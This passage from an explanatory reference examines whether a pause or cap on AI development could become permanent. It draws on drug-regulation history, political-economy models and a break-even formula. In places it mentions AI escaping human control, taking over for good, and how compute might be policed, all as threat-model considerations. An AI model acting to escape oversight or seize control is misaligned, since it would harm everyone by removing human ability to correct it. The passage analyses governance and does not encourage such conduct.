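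*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the act as a bargain between the FDA, Congress and interest groups, intended to benefit drug companies and organised patients. The paper explains that the act changed the agency's behaviour because a missed deadline is easy to see and may soon cost the agency money, while the effects of a hasty decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. Before the 1992 deadlines, the FDA could delay a drug without anyone much noticing.

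The fee for an application that included clinical data was $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year, and fees of all kinds provide about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. To stop Congress from replacing public money with company money, the act lets the agency collect fees only if public funding stays above a set level, as the American Action Forum explains.

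Reviews became much faster. The average fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as reported in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives an average of more than 29 months when the act passed, and a median now of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. (Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the improvement a little, since a few very slow reviews pull an average up.)

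The Chamber adds that 70% of new medicines once reached other countries first, whereas about 70% now win their first approval in the United States. BIO (2026), which represents biotechnology companies, considers the drug lag "substantially eliminated". Both groups give the act most of the credit and want Congress to renew it. American drug prices probably helped too, since they are the highest in the world and give companies a good reason to apply there first. Even so, the FDA cut years from its reviews while still requiring proof that a drug works. Much of the earlier delay arose because the agency had too few staff and little reason to hurry.

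### What faster reviews gained and cost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used sales figures to estimate how much patients and companies gained from having drugs on the market earlier. The total was $14–31 billion, of which $7–11 billion went to the companies. They converted this total into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

The two ranges match at $100,000 per year of life, so the second is the first converted from dollars into years, rather than a count of how much longer patients lived. The total includes company profits. Without them, the same conversion gives 70,000 to 200,000 years of life.

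Philipson and colleagues also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the act's first two terms and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the act was responsible for every withdrawal and that the drugs had helped nobody. On these assumptions, the act led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which they call an extreme upper bound.

It was not extreme enough because of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and that increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, but people never report most side effects. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and several colleagues instead compared patients in a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx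 had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those people died, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000. At 16 years of life per death, the figure that Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx alone took roughly 630,000 to a million years of life, at least twice their highest estimate of the years the act had gained.

One of Graham's superiors dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the true number may be lower. It is also unclear how many of them faster review caused. Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998, and the FDA granted it six months later. A 29-month review would still have been under way in mid-2000, when the agency received a trial showing extra heart attacks. But the FDA left Vioxx on the market after seeing that trial and took until 2002 to strengthen the warning, so a slower FDA might have approved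 it anyway. Whether the act saved more life than was lost because of it depends mostly on whether a slower FDA would have approved Vioxx.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA and Carpenter then found mistakes in each other's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. About 13 of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline (15%) later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with about 11 of 226 others (5%). Vioxx was one of the drugs approved just before a deadline, according to CTV News.

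A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. It is harder to rule out that the two groups of drugs differed to begin with, since reviewers probably take longer over drugs they have doubts about. In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching similar drugs, and again found more problems among those approved just before a deadline. They suspect that reviewers under pressure spend too little time at the end on warnings and labels.

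In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question with cleaned data and more allowance for differences between drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the objection about differences between drugs is a good one. The deadlines probably caused some rushed decisions, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that the act may still have done more good than harm.

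### The renewal due in 2027

The user-fee act expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently on 30 September 2022, the day the previous term ran out. The current term ends on 30 September 2027.

The FDA and the drug industry have finished negotiating their next user-fee agreement, and in August 2026 the agency published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) summarises them. The terms include an outside assessment of why promising applications fail at the first attempt, and new meetings to resolve factory problems before they delay a drug. They would also halve application fees for companies that run an early trial in the United States. The main review deadlines would stay the same, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The agency held a public meeting in September and took comments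 until mid-October.

Congress still has to pass the law renewing the user fees. After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official expected the change in Congress to make little difference to renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, suggests that the industry will have to help get the renewal through a Democratic Congress. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) warned that recent renewals have all taken unexpected turns, and that politicians may use a bill they have to pass as a bargaining chip.

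Renewing the FDA's fees has so far worked better than renewing the annual ban on funding embryo research, which Congress copies from one year to the next. If the fees lapse, the FDA loses much of its money and companies wait longer, so both have a reason to negotiate early and ask for improvements. In the 2022 renewal, for example, the agency promised guidance on Bayesian statistics, which let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. It published the draft in 2026, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports.

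But only the fees expire, not the approval requirement. If Congress failed to renew the act, companies would still need approval for every new drug, and the FDA would have fewer people to review them. Federal embryo research had a similar problem in 1980, when its ethics board lapsed but the requirement for the board's review remained. A law that capped AI and funded the testing needed to lift the cap could have the same problem if the funding expired but the cap did not.

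### Delayed drugs and drugs that nobody developed

Researchers can estimate the harm from delaying a drug fairly directly because the drug already exists. Trials show roughly how much it helps, sales show how many people take it, and the files show how long the review lasted. If timolol saved 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year, the seven-month wait after the Norwegian trial led to about 4,000 to 6,000 preventable deaths. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan applied similar reasoning to the Covid vaccines of 2020 and concluded that approving them quickly had unprecedented net benefits. Such estimates can still be badly wrong, as Vioxx shows, but later evidence can correct them.

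There are no trials, sales or files for drugs that companies never developed. Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year are the difference between the actual number of new drugs and a predicted one, and nobody can name any of them or say which diseases they would have treated. A cap on AI that ended would mostly cause losses like those from slow drug reviews, while a permanent cap would cause losses like Peltzman's, and people living under it would have little more than models for estimating them.

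The best attempts to measure how many drugs were never developed because of delay compare kinds of research that face different delays. In 2015 Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies ran far fewer trials for cancers that patients survive for a long time. Showing that a drug prolongs life takes longer for these cancers, which leaves less time on the patent. There was no such gap among blood cancers, where the FDA had long accepted changes in the blood or bone marrow as evidence that a drug works. Budish, Roin and Williams estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. That figure assumes that the extra research would have been about as productive as past research, and the loss it measures is due to patent law as well as the FDA.

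## What makes restrictions last, and whether AI shares it

Some of the restrictions described so far ended within months, and others have lasted for decades. How long they lasted depended partly on the size of the danger, but also on who had to agree to a change, who had come to benefit from the rule, and what people feared would happen when it ended. Eight mechanisms could keep a cap on AI in place after the reason for it is gone, and people drafting or criticizing a cap can look for signs of each in advance.

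### An exit condition nobody can meet

Some restrictions last because they end only when someone meets a stated condition, and nobody does. This is likely to happen when no one can describe what evidence would be enough, or when the people who would have to supply it gain nothing by doing so. Ending California's ban on new reactors, for example, depends on a federal waste site that Nevada's politicians have fought.

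A cap on AI could easily have this fault. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include Nobel laureates, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety, according to *Pause Advocacy*, an overview of the movement. Scientists have no agreed test for when they have reached a consensus, so opponents of lifting the ban could keep disputing that one exists. Bostrom thinks that allowing superintelligence once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than banning it outright, but that sensible standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

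Safety tests may also be too imprecise. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time, and a system with a 20% chance fails 20% of the time. If regulators gave each system five such tests, the safer one would pass them all 59% of the time and the more dangerous one 33%. Regulators would therefore learn little from five straight passes about which system they had tested. Real tests may be better, but regulators would need much better ones to enforce a law requiring, say, a risk below 1%.

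A good test might still not help if rival countries had to run it together. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith describes how approval could work within one country. A company gives a regulator its evidence that the next system is safe, and the regulator keeps the company's methods secret from competitors. The United States and China have no neutral body that could do this for both. American developers would expect Chinese inspectors to pass on the developers' algorithms, which would help any secret Chinese project. A safe system might never get approval because its owner would not let anybody examine it.

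Carlsmith prefers standards for each new level of capability to a single pause that ends when somebody solves alignment once and for all. Developers are more likely to meet a standard for a slightly stronger system than one for superintelligence in general.

### Many actors who can block repeal

A restriction is harder to remove when more people have to agree to lift it. Keeping the rule then takes fewer votes than lifting it. For example, just over a quarter of the votes cast can preserve the whaling moratorium. If each party whose agreement is needed has an independent 80% chance of favouring repeal, the chance that all of them favour it is 64% with two parties, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

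How hard an AI cap would be to lift depends on who adopts it. An American agency that imposed a cap under its existing powers could usually lift it under the same powers. If Congress wrote the cap into law, both chambers would have to pass a repeal, and the president could veto it. Lifting a cap set by treaty might require the consent of every major power, and a country that expected to fall behind once development resumed would have a reason to find each safety case unconvincing.

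But a country can also leave a treaty, as Japan left the whaling commission. Japan's departure had little effect on the moratorium elsewhere, but if the United States or China withdrew from an AI treaty, the cap would probably end for everybody. So even if many vetoes made an AI treaty hard to amend, it would still be fairly easy to break. The cap might well not be permanent, but it could collapse suddenly, when nobody was ready.

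### Groups that gain from the ban

Economists usually explain that wasteful policies survive because a few people gain a lot from them and organise to defend them, while many people each lose a little and leave the lobbying to others. One sign of this is that a rule's defenders rely on reasons that played no part in its adoption. Another is that the businesses it regulates lobby to keep it, as drug companies do for the user fees that fund the reviews of their drugs.

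When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether they wanted safety or a strategic retreat. A cap by itself would protect their lead poorly, because followers could keep improving until they reached the limit, and then everyone would sell much the same product. The leaders would gain more if the cap came with licences and inspections that small competitors could not afford.

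Workers are a larger group. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill, quotes the sponsors as wanting to stop a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs and build an AI that destroys the planet. If safety researchers removed the danger to the planet, supporters who cared mainly about jobs would still want the law. Concern about jobs matters less for a cap near human level, because AI below that cap could already do most of the work those supporters want to protect.

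### Voters who do not know whether they would gain

A majority can vote to keep a restriction even when lifting it would make a majority better off, and no lobby is needed. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, worked out how this happens. They wanted to explain why governments so often refuse to cut tariffs when economists expect the country to gain. The same reasoning works for a cap on AI. Suppose that 100 people vote on lifting one, with these results:

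| Voters | Number | Result for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will gain, and know it | 40 | +5 | +200 |
| Will gain, but do not know it | 20 | +5 | +100 |
| Will lose, but do not know it | 40 | −3 | −120 |
| Everybody | 100 | | +180 |

The 60 uncertain voters know that if the cap is lifted, 20 of them will gain 5 points each and 40 will lose 3, but they don't know who will gain. Each therefore expects (20 × 5 − 40 × 3) ÷ 60, or a loss of a third of a point. All 60 vote to keep the cap and it survives by 60 votes to 40, although lifting it would have benefited 60 people and produced a net gain of 180 points. This happens without any voter making a mistake or being afraid of risk, since they care only about the average result.

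If they vote again the next year, the result will be the same, because the 20 hidden winners still don't know they would gain. Voters can correct the opposite error more easily. Suppose that 10 people know they will gain 5, and that of the other 90, 20 will gain 5 and 70 will lose 1. The uncertain voters now expect to gain a third of a point each, so everybody votes to lift the cap. Afterwards 70 people find they are worse off and can vote to restore it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours the existing policy.

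The second half of Fernandez and Rodrik's argument is weaker than the first. Ciccone's 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* points out that people respond to a reform by moving into the activities that benefit from it, and then vote to keep it. A majority might therefore keep a reform that it would have rejected if everyone had known the outcome. Lifting a cap on AI might also be irreversible. Voters can reinstate a tariff, but they cannot recall a superhuman system that thousands of people have copied or that has escaped human control. This gives them a sensible reason for caution that is separate from Fernandez and Rodrik's mechanism.

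Better information could change the result. If 11 of the 20 hidden winners found out that they would gain, the vote would be 51 to 49 for lifting the cap. Compensation could also work. The uncertain voters expect to lose 20 points in total, so the 40 certain winners could win them over by giving up slightly more than half a point each. They would probably have to do this in advance, because once the cap was gone, the 60 people who had gained would outnumber the 40 who had lost and could vote to stop any further compensation.

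The model fits fears about jobs and income well, since few people can predict how they would do in an economy with superhuman AI, but it fits the fear of extinction badly because everyone would share that loss. If lifting the cap also brought cures for common diseases, far fewer than 40 people in 100 might expect to lose.

Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each country an authoritarian government opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. They add that large trade reforms have almost always come with an economic crisis or a change of regime. A cap on AI might likewise survive years of reasonable argument against it and then be lifted quickly when a new government takes office.

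### Stigma

A restriction that begins as a precaution can turn into a moral rule, and then politicians risk their reputations by asking whether it is still needed. In 2019, for example, a House subcommittee left out the rider on heritable genome editing, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The clearest sign of stigma is opposition to research that might show whether the danger is real. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. No law explicitly forbids it, but protests by scientists and activists have stopped even experiments.

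Stigmatising AI as a whole would be difficult while people use it at work every day. Superintelligence is an easier target, because nobody yet depends on it. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it as a practical measure than if it follows a mass movement against AI that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Campaigners may never get a cap without strong public feeling, but the same feeling could later prevent anyone from lifting it.

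### Loss of skilled people and firms

During a long halt, experts retire, suppliers close and students choose other subjects. The first American reactors after a thirty-year gap were slow and expensive to build, partly because the workforce had no experience. A fall in the number of people who have recently done the work is a sign that expertise is being lost.

AI Impacts notes that most innovation in an industry happens in one city or a few, and that such clusters are hard to build. When regulation destroys one, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre, produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, but its research community broke up after antitrust action against AT&T in the 1980s. AI Impacts thinks some technologies may never have been invented as a result.

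A complete halt to AI would probably cause similar losses. A cap near human level would cause much smaller ones, because companies could keep training, improving and selling systems below the limit, and chip-makers would still have customers. AI also differs from nuclear engineering in that the product can preserve much of the expertise. Even after twenty years, a company could ask a model that can write and debug training software how the last generation of large systems was built.

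### Fear of the jump when the cap ends

Chips and algorithms keep improving while a cap is in place, so the longer it lasts, the larger the jump in AI capabilities that could follow its removal. This gives officials a reason to be afraid of lifting it. A sign of this fear is that they treat the time a restriction has already lasted as a reason to extend it. They might fear a surge like the one that followed the nuclear-test moratorium, when more tests took place in the year after it collapsed than in any other year.

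Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued through a ten-year cap, the same performance would need about 33,000 times less computing power at the end than at the beginning. The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, which implies a reduction of anywhere from about 17 million times to about 380 times. Progress would slow if the cap reduced spending on research, as Carlsmith and AI Impacts expect.

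Still, an AI cap would show this mechanism more clearly than almost any earlier restriction. Whaling, for example, does not become more dangerous the longer it is banned. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware and governments can no longer control them. Raising the cap in small steps would avoid much of the problem, because no single step would release ten years of progress at once.

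### Repeated postponement

People may also keep a cap because they put off lifting it each time the date arrives, like Bostrom's swimmer who stops at the edge of the cold water. Many economic models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but Bostrom calculates that this rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's delay, which is far too high for other decisions. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, explains the delay better.

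Suppose launching superintelligence has an immediate downside of 10, mostly in risk, and a benefit of 15 a year later. At a constant discount rate of 10% a year, the benefit is worth 13.6 on launch day, which is more than the downside. Ten years before launch, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so the launch looks worthwhile then too.

Now suppose people divide each cost or benefit by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Ten years before the launch, the cost counts as 10/11, or 0.91, and the benefit as 15/12, or 1.25, so they agree to go ahead. On launch day, the cost counts as 10 and the benefit as only 7.5, so they postpone. They can sincerely set another date ten years away and then postpone again when it arrives.

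The sign that a temporary restriction is becoming permanent is that its end date is repeatedly postponed, by about the same amount each time, without new evidence to explain the delay. The flu researchers who planned a sixty-day pause in 2012 resumed after a year, but they missed only one date, so their pause is at most a mild example. An AI cap would be vulnerable to this pattern if somebody had to decide to lift it, and much less so if it rose automatically unless somebody decided to stop it.

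In Bostrom's other route to endless delay, each generation of decision-makers is healthy enough to prefer waiting. That doesn't fit today's leaders very well. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, so if they considered only their own lifespans, they would have more reason to hurry than most of the people they govern.

### Pressures that would end a cap

The most obvious pressure against a lasting cap is money. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) quotes one view that business competition makes it impossible to stop models from getting better. Even people who want to slow down see a lot to gain from AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress but also predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Biologists who wanted to return to work helped end the recombinant DNA pause within months, and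 AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists did.

AI Impacts doubts that commercial value is decisive. It argued in 2023 that legislators have only been told that AI will make their country rich, and that they have heard similar promises about other technologies. The argument is weaker now because governments have seen much more of what AI can do. But it may still apply to a cap near human level, because the profits from superhuman AI would still be a forecast, even though companies would be earning a great deal from the AI they were allowed to sell.

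Rivalry between states may be a stronger pressure. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (September 2026) lists geopolitics as an obstacle to a slowdown, along with competition and the US government's reluctance. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. China dismissed the American companies' proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

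Carlsmith shows that two rival countries might nevertheless hold back without anyone forcing them. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither races. If the other country is racing, racing too lowers the risk and gives you a chance of winning. If it is waiting, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so waiting is probably better. Whether both countries are racing or both are waiting, neither has a reason to change alone.

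This implies, though Carlsmith does not say so, that a cap rivals observe out of fear would tend to weaken as the danger fell. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk from building superintelligence first from 50% to 12%. Racing would then be only two percentage points riskier than waiting, and winning may seem worth the extra risk. Anyone worried about permanence should want the cap to weaken as the danger falls, but it would also weaken if one government wrongly decided that the danger had never been real.

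Cheaper computing would weaken a cap even if every government supported it. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped advancing, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. These figures assume that the smaller project has access to the best algorithms and that research continues at its recent pace, so catching up would probably take longer if the world were trying hard to stop that research.

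People disagree most about enforcement, and sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same history. The Washington Free Beacon argues that an AI treaty would fail because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty failed. There were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified it, and four more states have acquired the bomb since. AI Impacts considers the record mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could, and by its count only the United States and France developed theirs independently.

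AI is in some ways harder to control than a reactor or a bomb. Researchers can work remotely, and anyone with a finished model can send it abroad as a file. The Washington Free Beacon reports that hackers have already used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to attack Taiwanese government websites. But training the most capable systems takes large data centres, and the best chips come from a supply chain that depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment-maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Inspectors can find data centres more easily than they can detect research on algorithms. Carlsmith therefore thinks governments could police computing power fairly well for some years, but that stopping algorithmic research worldwide would take surveillance intrusive enough to be dangerous itself.

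### Who imposes the pause

The balance between these pressures depends on how many people the pause binds and how many are free to ignore it. Bostrom compares three cases.

The first is a pause by the leading developer. If one company is ahead when superintelligence comes within reach, it can use its lead to take extra precautions without falling behind. This doesn't require a regulator or an inspectorate, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That competitor might agree to stop too if the case for caution were strong enough, but as more companies reached the same point, one of them would eventually go ahead. The weakness is that the pause can last no longer than the lead, which Bostrom puts at a small number of months.

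A government moratorium binds every company in the country, so it can last longer, but Bostrom also sees a greater risk that it will last too long. It brings in bureaucrats, who may prefer rules that are easy to check over rules that reduce danger. If the law exempts national security, it also brings in the military. Companies abroad can keep developing AI, and their progress puts pressure on the government to relent.

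An international prohibition removes that pressure. If every country took part and inspectors could detect cheating, nobody would continue the work and show the participants what they were missing. Bostrom considers this kind of pause the most likely to become permanent. More limited agreements would be less risky. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, for example, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

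The risk that a pause becomes permanent rises from one case to the next because fewer outsiders can end it without a vote. But those outsiders could also build the dangerous system the pause is meant to prevent. Anyone who wants a cap strong enough to work therefore has to accept a higher risk that it becomes permanent, or find a way to end it that doesn't depend on the cap failing.

### How long people expect a cap to last

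Bostrom and Barnett fear that a pause could last too long, but neither objects to every pause. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a similar position. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance that within a century people would be dead or living in a society in steep decline. On those numbers, a permanent ban is worse than going ahead, but a short, carefully designed pause could still be a good idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes how supporters of regulation cite nuclear power as evidence. Alexander writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, although a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The supporters expect regulators to prevent bad things, even if they prevent good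 things too.

AI Impacts rejects Alexander's picture of a world without AI. It points out that Americans did not finish any reactor begun after 1978 until 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic. Someone told this in 1978 might have expected the cause to be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, but life otherwise went on as normal. Weak demand and high interest rates mattered more than AI Impacts allows, but that hardly affects its argument. AI Impacts thinks a ban on superhuman AI could likewise last for half a century without any disaster, while other technologies went on improving.

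This is a good reply to predictions of collapse, but it only partly answers the objection about lost benefits. Americans who went without new reactors still had electricity from coal and gas, whereas people without superhuman AI might have no substitute for a cure that only it could find. They would be no worse off than people are today, and perhaps much better off, but they might still miss an enormous benefit.

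Most pause supporters want a pause to end when people broadly agree that it is safe to proceed, rather than after a fixed term. Some would also accept broad agreement to take the remaining risk. On this view, a pause that lasts eighty years because agreement takes that long has worked as intended. This answers people who assume that any long pause is a mistake, but not the worry about entrenchment, because the people who have to agree may by then have jobs, beliefs or investments that depend on the pause.

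Some supporters expect a very long wait. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to make it safe. Carlsmith estimates that this would take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the technique and then wait for the people it produced to grow up and do the work.

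Carlsmith agrees that permanently losing the main benefits of superintelligence could be catastrophic, and thinks that deciding never to build it would be a serious mistake. But he doubts that the world could carry out such a decision. Too many actors could develop dangerous AI, a new government might abandon an agreement, and algorithmic research is hard to monitor. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could, with reasonable confidence, maintain a restriction for at least a few years, which would also be the most useful years for safety research.

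Others fear that any slowdown will be much too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown would have to end before the work was done.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Anthropic's first step, a promise to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving later ones. Häggström had compared Amodei's original proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after learning about the 14 days.

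All the promises AI companies had made by December 2026 support this last group. Nobody has adopted a cap, and the only concrete delay lasts two weeks. This is good evidence that a serious restriction is hard to start, but it tells us little about how hard one would be to end. A law that overcame this resistance would need unusually broad support, which would also help preserve it.

### Can a cap be both unenforceable and permanent?

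Critics often argue both that a cap would collapse and that it would become permanent. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that a pause is unlikely to work and that the global enforcement it would need could bring permanent tyranny. A critic can reasonably raise both risks, but their probabilities can't total more than 100%. Someone who thinks a cap has a 90% chance of collapsing within ten years can give it at most a 10% chance of lasting longer.

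Part of the conflict disappears once people specify how long a delay they mean. Barnett's estimate covers delays of ten years or more, while the argument about a police state covers delays of at least a few decades. A cap that lasted 25 years and then broke down would fit both claims.

Harsher enforcement might make a cap last longer, but with the consequences Belrose fears. AI Impacts doubts that it would help a cap last, arguing that an institution survives for centuries only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and that a police state has no special advantage in doing so.

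A cap could also bind some people and not others, as the whaling moratorium does. An AI cap might stop public companies in law-abiding countries, whose data centres are easy to inspect, while military programmes and secret projects carried on. Patients and customers would miss out on new products, and everybody would still face most of the danger. A cap could therefore become permanent even if it were weakly enforced, because it would still bind those who would have used the technology openly, while people willing to break the rule ignored it.

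## Weighing the chance of permanence against the risk avoided

A cap on AI would do more harm than good if its chance of becoming permanent were above a certain threshold. That threshold ranges from zero to over 70%, depending mainly on how dangerous superhuman AI would be without a cap. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a cap would become permanent.

### A break-even formula

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and it leaves out a great deal. Suppose a future in which people build superhuman AI and it goes well is worth 1, and a catastrophe, in which AI kills everyone or takes control for good, is worth 0. A future in which nobody ever builds superhuman AI is worth *b*. The other quantities are:

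- *r*₀, the chance of catastrophe without a cap
- *r*₁, the chance of catastrophe if governments impose a cap and later lift it
- *d*, the share of the benefits that survives the delay
- *p*, the chance that nobody ever lifts the cap

Without a cap, the expected value is 1 − *r*₀. The cap is better when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₁)*d* + *pb* > 1 − *r*₀

If the cap would be worth having when it was certain to end, and a permanent cap would be worse than no cap, this means that *p* must be below

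[(1 − *r*₁)*d* − (1 − *r*₀)] ÷ [(1 − *r*₁)*d* − *b*]

Suppose a cap reduces the risk from 20% to 5%, the delay loses 5% of the benefits, and a world without superhuman AI is worth 0.05. A cap that is certain to end is worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is about 0.10 more than the 0.80 for no cap. If the cap never ends, its value falls by about 0.85, to 0.05. The cap is therefore worse than no cap if the chance that it becomes permanent is above about 12%.

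The table shows how the limit changes with the inputs. The delay costs 5% of the benefits in every row.

| Risk without a cap | Risk after a cap | Value of a world that never builds it | Cap is worth having if the chance of permanence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.05 | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 44% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.05 | Not worth having at any chance |

In the last row, the cap is not worth adopting even if it is certain to end, because it reduces risk by only three percentage points and the harm from the delay outweighs that benefit.

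When *b* is close to zero, a permanent cap is almost as bad as a catastrophe. Very roughly, a cap is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that it becomes permanent plus the loss from delay.

### Which inputs people dispute

Estimates of the risk without a cap vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries would pause out of self-interest, reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. It also cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The paper itself uses 15%, while a worked example from the AI Futures Project uses 75%. Changing *r*₀ from 20% to 15% in the first row of the table cuts the limit on *p* from 12% to 6%.

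The amount of risk a delay would avoid is just as uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that it depends heavily on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which takes nearly six halvings of the risk. If all the company's computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a one-year delay allows 30 months in all. But if the research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take over 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both limits.

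One of Gan's plans is to spend the delay entirely on safety research and then develop AI on the original schedule. If the research is just productive enough for this to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. With those figures and the other inputs in the first row of the table, a cap would be worth having even if it had a 76% chance of becoming permanent. But the risk figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and starting with a 5% risk would give a very different answer.

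The value *b* of a world that never builds superhuman AI is partly an ethical question. Someone who hopes for centuries of healthy life might put *b* near zero, while someone who would be content with today's world plus human-level AI might choose 0.5 or more. A higher cap also raises *b* because it allows more of the benefits. If *b* is greater than 1 − *r*₀, a cap is better than none even if it is certain to become permanent.

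The values of *p* and *d* also depend on whose interests matter. A ban that ended after a century would be permanent for nearly everyone alive today but only a delay for humanity. People who care mostly about the distant future should therefore use a lower *p* and a *d* closer to 1 than people who care mostly about those alive today. If delay caused no loss, the cap in the last row of the table would become worth having as long as its chance of permanence was below about 3%.

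### What the formula leaves out

Under a permanent cap, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still happen, and somebody might eventually build superhuman AI in secret. These dangers lower *b*, and some of them also make waiting riskier even if the cap ends. Overhang could also raise the risk after a long cap above what the formula assumes.

The formula also treats the chance of permanence as unrelated to the danger, but governments would have more reason to keep a cap if safety research failed. In a world where superhuman AI still had a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, people would lose very little by giving it up for good. The limits in the table are too strict if permanent caps mostly occur in worlds like that, and about right if they mostly result from politics or habit.

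Finally, some outcomes could be worse than everyone dying, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in servitude. These would count as less than zero. A cap would be worth more than the formula implies if it made such outcomes less likely, and less if enforcing it led to tyranny.

### A cap that lingers

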